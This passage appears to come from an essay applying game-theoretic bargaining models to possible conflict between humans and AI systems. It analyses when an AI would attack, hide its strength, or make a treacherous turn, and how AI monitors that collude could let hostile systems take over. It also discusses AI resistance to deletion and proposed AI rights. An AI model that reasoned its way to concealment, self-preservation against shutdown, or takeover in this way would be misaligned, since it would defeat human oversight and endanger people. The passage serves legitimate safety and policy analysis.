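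Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it in this game, because it already expects to be deleted if it behaves well, and a court can't make its position any worse. In terms of the attack condition, the AI loses so much by holding back that it will accept almost any risk.

A legal right not to be deleted solves this only for some payoffs. In one version of the game, people may still put the AI to work for their own ends but must treat it less harshly. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, while people get 3,500, so peace holds. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone, so no transfer works. The AI might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

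### What trade would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and the AI could make another deal the next day.

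In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a one-sided attack. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from people who would use threats to get better terms.

If the AI values the future less than the present, any number of exchanges can be insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein suggest that generally more exchanges would just be needed. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before it, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. The AI would have to value next year at about 80% or more of this year if exchanges were daily, and at over 99% if they were monthly. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the AI has to be patient, or trade has to be frequent or very profitable.

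Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Let V be the total value of trade to each side and q the chance that the other side attacks at the start. Trading is better when

q < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000).

If V is 5,001, a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If V is 10,000, that chance would have to exceed 83%. Trade that is barely worth more than conquest therefore does little to prevent war. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help even then, by signalling that people intend to trade.

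Fearon argues that repeated dealings can't produce cooperation between two gunslingers who each most want to kill the other by stealth, because a dead victim can't punish the killer in the next round. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem only by assuming that a living trading partner is eventually worth more than victory, so their proposal depends on whether people would have enough to sell to an AI.

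People might still be able to sell their labor to an AI that was better at every job. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because doing the work itself would use chips it needed for something more valuable. This is comparative advantage, the reason a lawyer who is good at tax returns may still hire an accountant. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to take that energy and do the work itself.

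Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much people could get from trade. An AI that could produce a fraction θ of its full output without people gains only 1 − θ from their cooperation, so if it doesn't care about people, it will give up at most that share of the resources. If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, then under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, people need a third of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that could produce 80% of its output alone would offer them at most 20%.

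The AI might concede more, up to 40%, if people could destroy a further 20% of its potential output in a conflict. But if its potential output doubled while the damage people could do stayed the same, it would concede at most 30%, again less than people need. So people could accept a peaceful settlement and still be worse off than if they had never built the AI.

### Good behaviour as evidence

A weak AI has reason to behave well whatever its aims. Suppose people let it have a share of 0.1, and it would lose another 0.1 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. It gains by attacking only when its chance of winning, p, is above 0.2. Until then, an AI that wants everything behaves like one that is content with its share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". A better chance of winning is enough to cause it, even if the AI's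 aims stay the same.

If a hostile AI would behave perfectly while weak, people can't learn anything about its aims from years of good behaviour, just as GPT-5.2's early restraint in Payne's games was a poor guide to how it played its last turns. Good behaviour is evidence only if hostile systems sometimes make mistakes. If people thought there was a 10% chance that an AI was hostile, and a hostile AI had a 5% chance of giving itself away each month, 20 months without such a mistake would lower their estimate to about 4%.

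Mohseni proves a related result about strength. Suppose highly capable AIs are not too common, and people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing and η the chance that people detect concealment. If an AI would lose less than (1 − η)V by hiding its strength, every highly capable AI hides it, including those that mean no harm. For example, if V is 10 and η is 0.6, an AI would hide its strength whenever it would lose less than 4 by doing so. Concealment is then not a sign of hostile aims, just as good behaviour is not a sign of friendly ones. Mohseni concludes that people should not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

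The argument for a treacherous turn assumes that the AI will still be able to attack later. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance next year, and that victory is worth 1 to it and fighting a war subtracts 0.02. If there is a 90% chance that its owner will replace it before then, and it gets nothing from peace in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.58, or about 0.06. Attacking now is worth 0.08. A hostile AI in this position would attack while it was still weak, and would probably fail. It might still wait if it expected its successor to share its aims.

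Rights that protected an AI from replacement would remove this reason to attack early. They would also give a hostile AI time to grow stronger, and make an AI's good behaviour weaker evidence that it isn't hostile.

### Whether each side would act as one

*AI Rights for Human Safety* treats humanity as one player and AI as another. *From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that a model with two unified players is too simple.

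People might act together if an AI openly attacked them. Salib and Goldstein expect governments to support a company whose AI resisted deletion, and a broader coalition to respond if an AI killed even one executive. This makes R high for a small attack, so joint retaliation could make attacks rarer. It could also make them more severe, because an AI willing to attack at all has reason to try to disable everyone who might respond.

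People would find it harder to act together before an attack. A company that deletes an AI benefits from replacing it with a more obedient one, but everyone shares the danger if the AI fights back. The company may therefore provoke a conflict that people as a whole would rather avoid.

Competition among suppliers would also weaken people's bargaining position. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. The AI may depend completely on human labour or chips and still pay very little for them. The suppliers would have to act together to get more, as the Hansa towns tried to do against Bruges. Even then, the benefits would go to those who controlled the supply, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

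Separate AI systems face similar difficulties. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of one system could behave like a single agent if they had identical goals and could coordinate. But if each copy wanted resources for itself, they would be rivals. Suppose an attack needs ten systems, each with a 70% chance of joining. All ten join about 3% of the time if they decide independently, but 70% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

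Different systems could still learn to cooperate. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then funding shared research, and eventually taxing one another to pay for protection. They could fight a civil war without a government. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs, which might have trouble coordinating, but each new design is another chance to create a hostile system.

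People's most useful allies against a hostile AI might be other AI systems, if those systems stayed loyal. In another of Mohseni's models, AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Friendly systems leave a share x of their resources to people, and hostile ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a hostile system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Hostile systems spread if the fraction they expect to lose, σq, is less than x.

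Suppose x is 0.2, σ is 0.8 and q is 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.4, which is greater than x, so hostile systems die out. If the monitors are AI systems, however, q falls as hostile systems become more common. Once more than half of the systems are hostile, the expected penalty is less than x and they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group they watch.

A contributor to the forum discussion *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* finds it plausible that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for people would try to take control. If AI systems don't act as one, or if they have some concern for people, the contributor considers the outcome hard to predict.

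### An AI that doesn't fear loss

The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if it minds losing. An AI might not value its own survival, in which case C in the attack condition could be close to zero and the threat would have little effect. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI can't achieve its goals after being deleted or given new ones, so almost any goal gives it a reason to survive. This doesn't apply to an AI that could achieve its goals before anyone responded. To stop such an AI, people would need deterrence by denial.

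An AI might also value its survival but like to gamble. Fearon's result assumes that neither side prefers an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon finds this reasonable for most national leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception, but an AI has no similar history to judge by. In the original example, suppose the AI values a share x at x², so that half of the resources is worth a quarter as much to it as all of them. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war then shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5. If the AI values a share at x³, it needs about 0.58 to prefer peace, which is more than 0.5, so no settlement is possible.

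An AI that could achieve everything it wanted with 5% of the resources would have little reason to risk a war for the rest. If the value it places on a share of resources rises steadily up to 5% and then levels off, it would prefer any share above 1% to fighting, and the bargaining range would run from 1% to 50%. An AI's willingness to settle may therefore depend more on whether its goals have a limit than on whether it fears deletion.

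### Rights that strengthen the AI

One objection to giving AIs rights is that they could spend their property on weapons, political influence or improving themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for most systems, because people can control weak ones anyway and an overwhelmingly strong one has no need to trade. For systems between these extremes, they argue that war is almost certain without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it.

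That near-certainty comes from their payoff table. Suppose people would lose half of the wars fought without AI rights, and that with rights there is a chance b that an AI grows too strong to resist and defeats them. If war is certain without rights, granting them reduces the chance of defeat as long as b is below 50%. If the chance of war without rights is only 20%, b has to be below 10%. The case for rights is much weaker if the default is less dangerous than Salib and Goldstein assume.

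They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI might lose its property if it improved itself without human supervision or bought weapons. An AI with property has something a court can take away, unlike a system that expects to be deleted anyway. Salib and Goldstein also suggest preparing a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, because losing that production would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

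*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should have an unalienable right to own its computing power and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An AI whose existence was secure would find a violent takeover inefficient. People would extend these rights gradually as each side showed that it could be trusted. But a hostile AI has good reason to appear trustworthy until it is strong enough to attack, and the possibility of such a treacherous turn makes its good behavior unreliable evidence. Because the rights would be unalienable, people also couldn't withdraw them if granting them proved to be a mistake.

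### Bargains with a growing power

Fearon's model of a rising power shows why people might attack an AI that had done nothing wrong. Suppose the disputed resources yield 1 a year and each year's yield is worth 0.9 times the previous year's, so owning them forever is worth 10. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war fought this year and a 30% chance in any later year. Fighting a war would reduce people's payoff by 2.

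If people attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7. If they wait, the most the AI can give them this year is 1. From next year, it can raise its demands until accepting is barely better for them than fighting, which will then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 2, or 5. That is worth 4.5 today, so waiting is worth at most 5.5, and they attack. The AI would promise them three quarters of the resources forever, worth 7.5, but they have no reason to believe the promise.

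In general, the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the cost of war to the declining side, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one. In the example, a rise from 10% to just over 13% would be enough. An AI that foresees such an attack may decide to strike first, or to hide how fast it is growing.

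The result is so sensitive because Fearon lets the rising side make every demand and keep all the savings from peace. If a war would also cost the AI 2, and the two sides split the combined saving of 4 equally, waiting would be worth up to 7.3 to people, so they would not attack. But an equal split wouldn't prevent an attack if the AI's chance of winning rose to 80%, because waiting would then be worth at most 2.8. Limits on how fast AI systems improve, which Goldstein recommends, would therefore help even if the systems kept improving.

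Salib and Goldstein argue that growth can also strengthen the peace, because the more an AI can accomplish with its chips, the more it gains by leaving other work to people. But in Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs people at all (θ = 1) gains nothing from trade, however capable it is. By this reasoning, people should watch how much of the work of making chips, supplying power and running data centres still depends on them.

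An AI that could bind itself in advance would solve the commitment problem. Mohseni advises creating such a commitment while people can still halt the transition to independent AI, because any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater strength. The commitment would still have to hold against an AI that might eventually outthink its enforcers.
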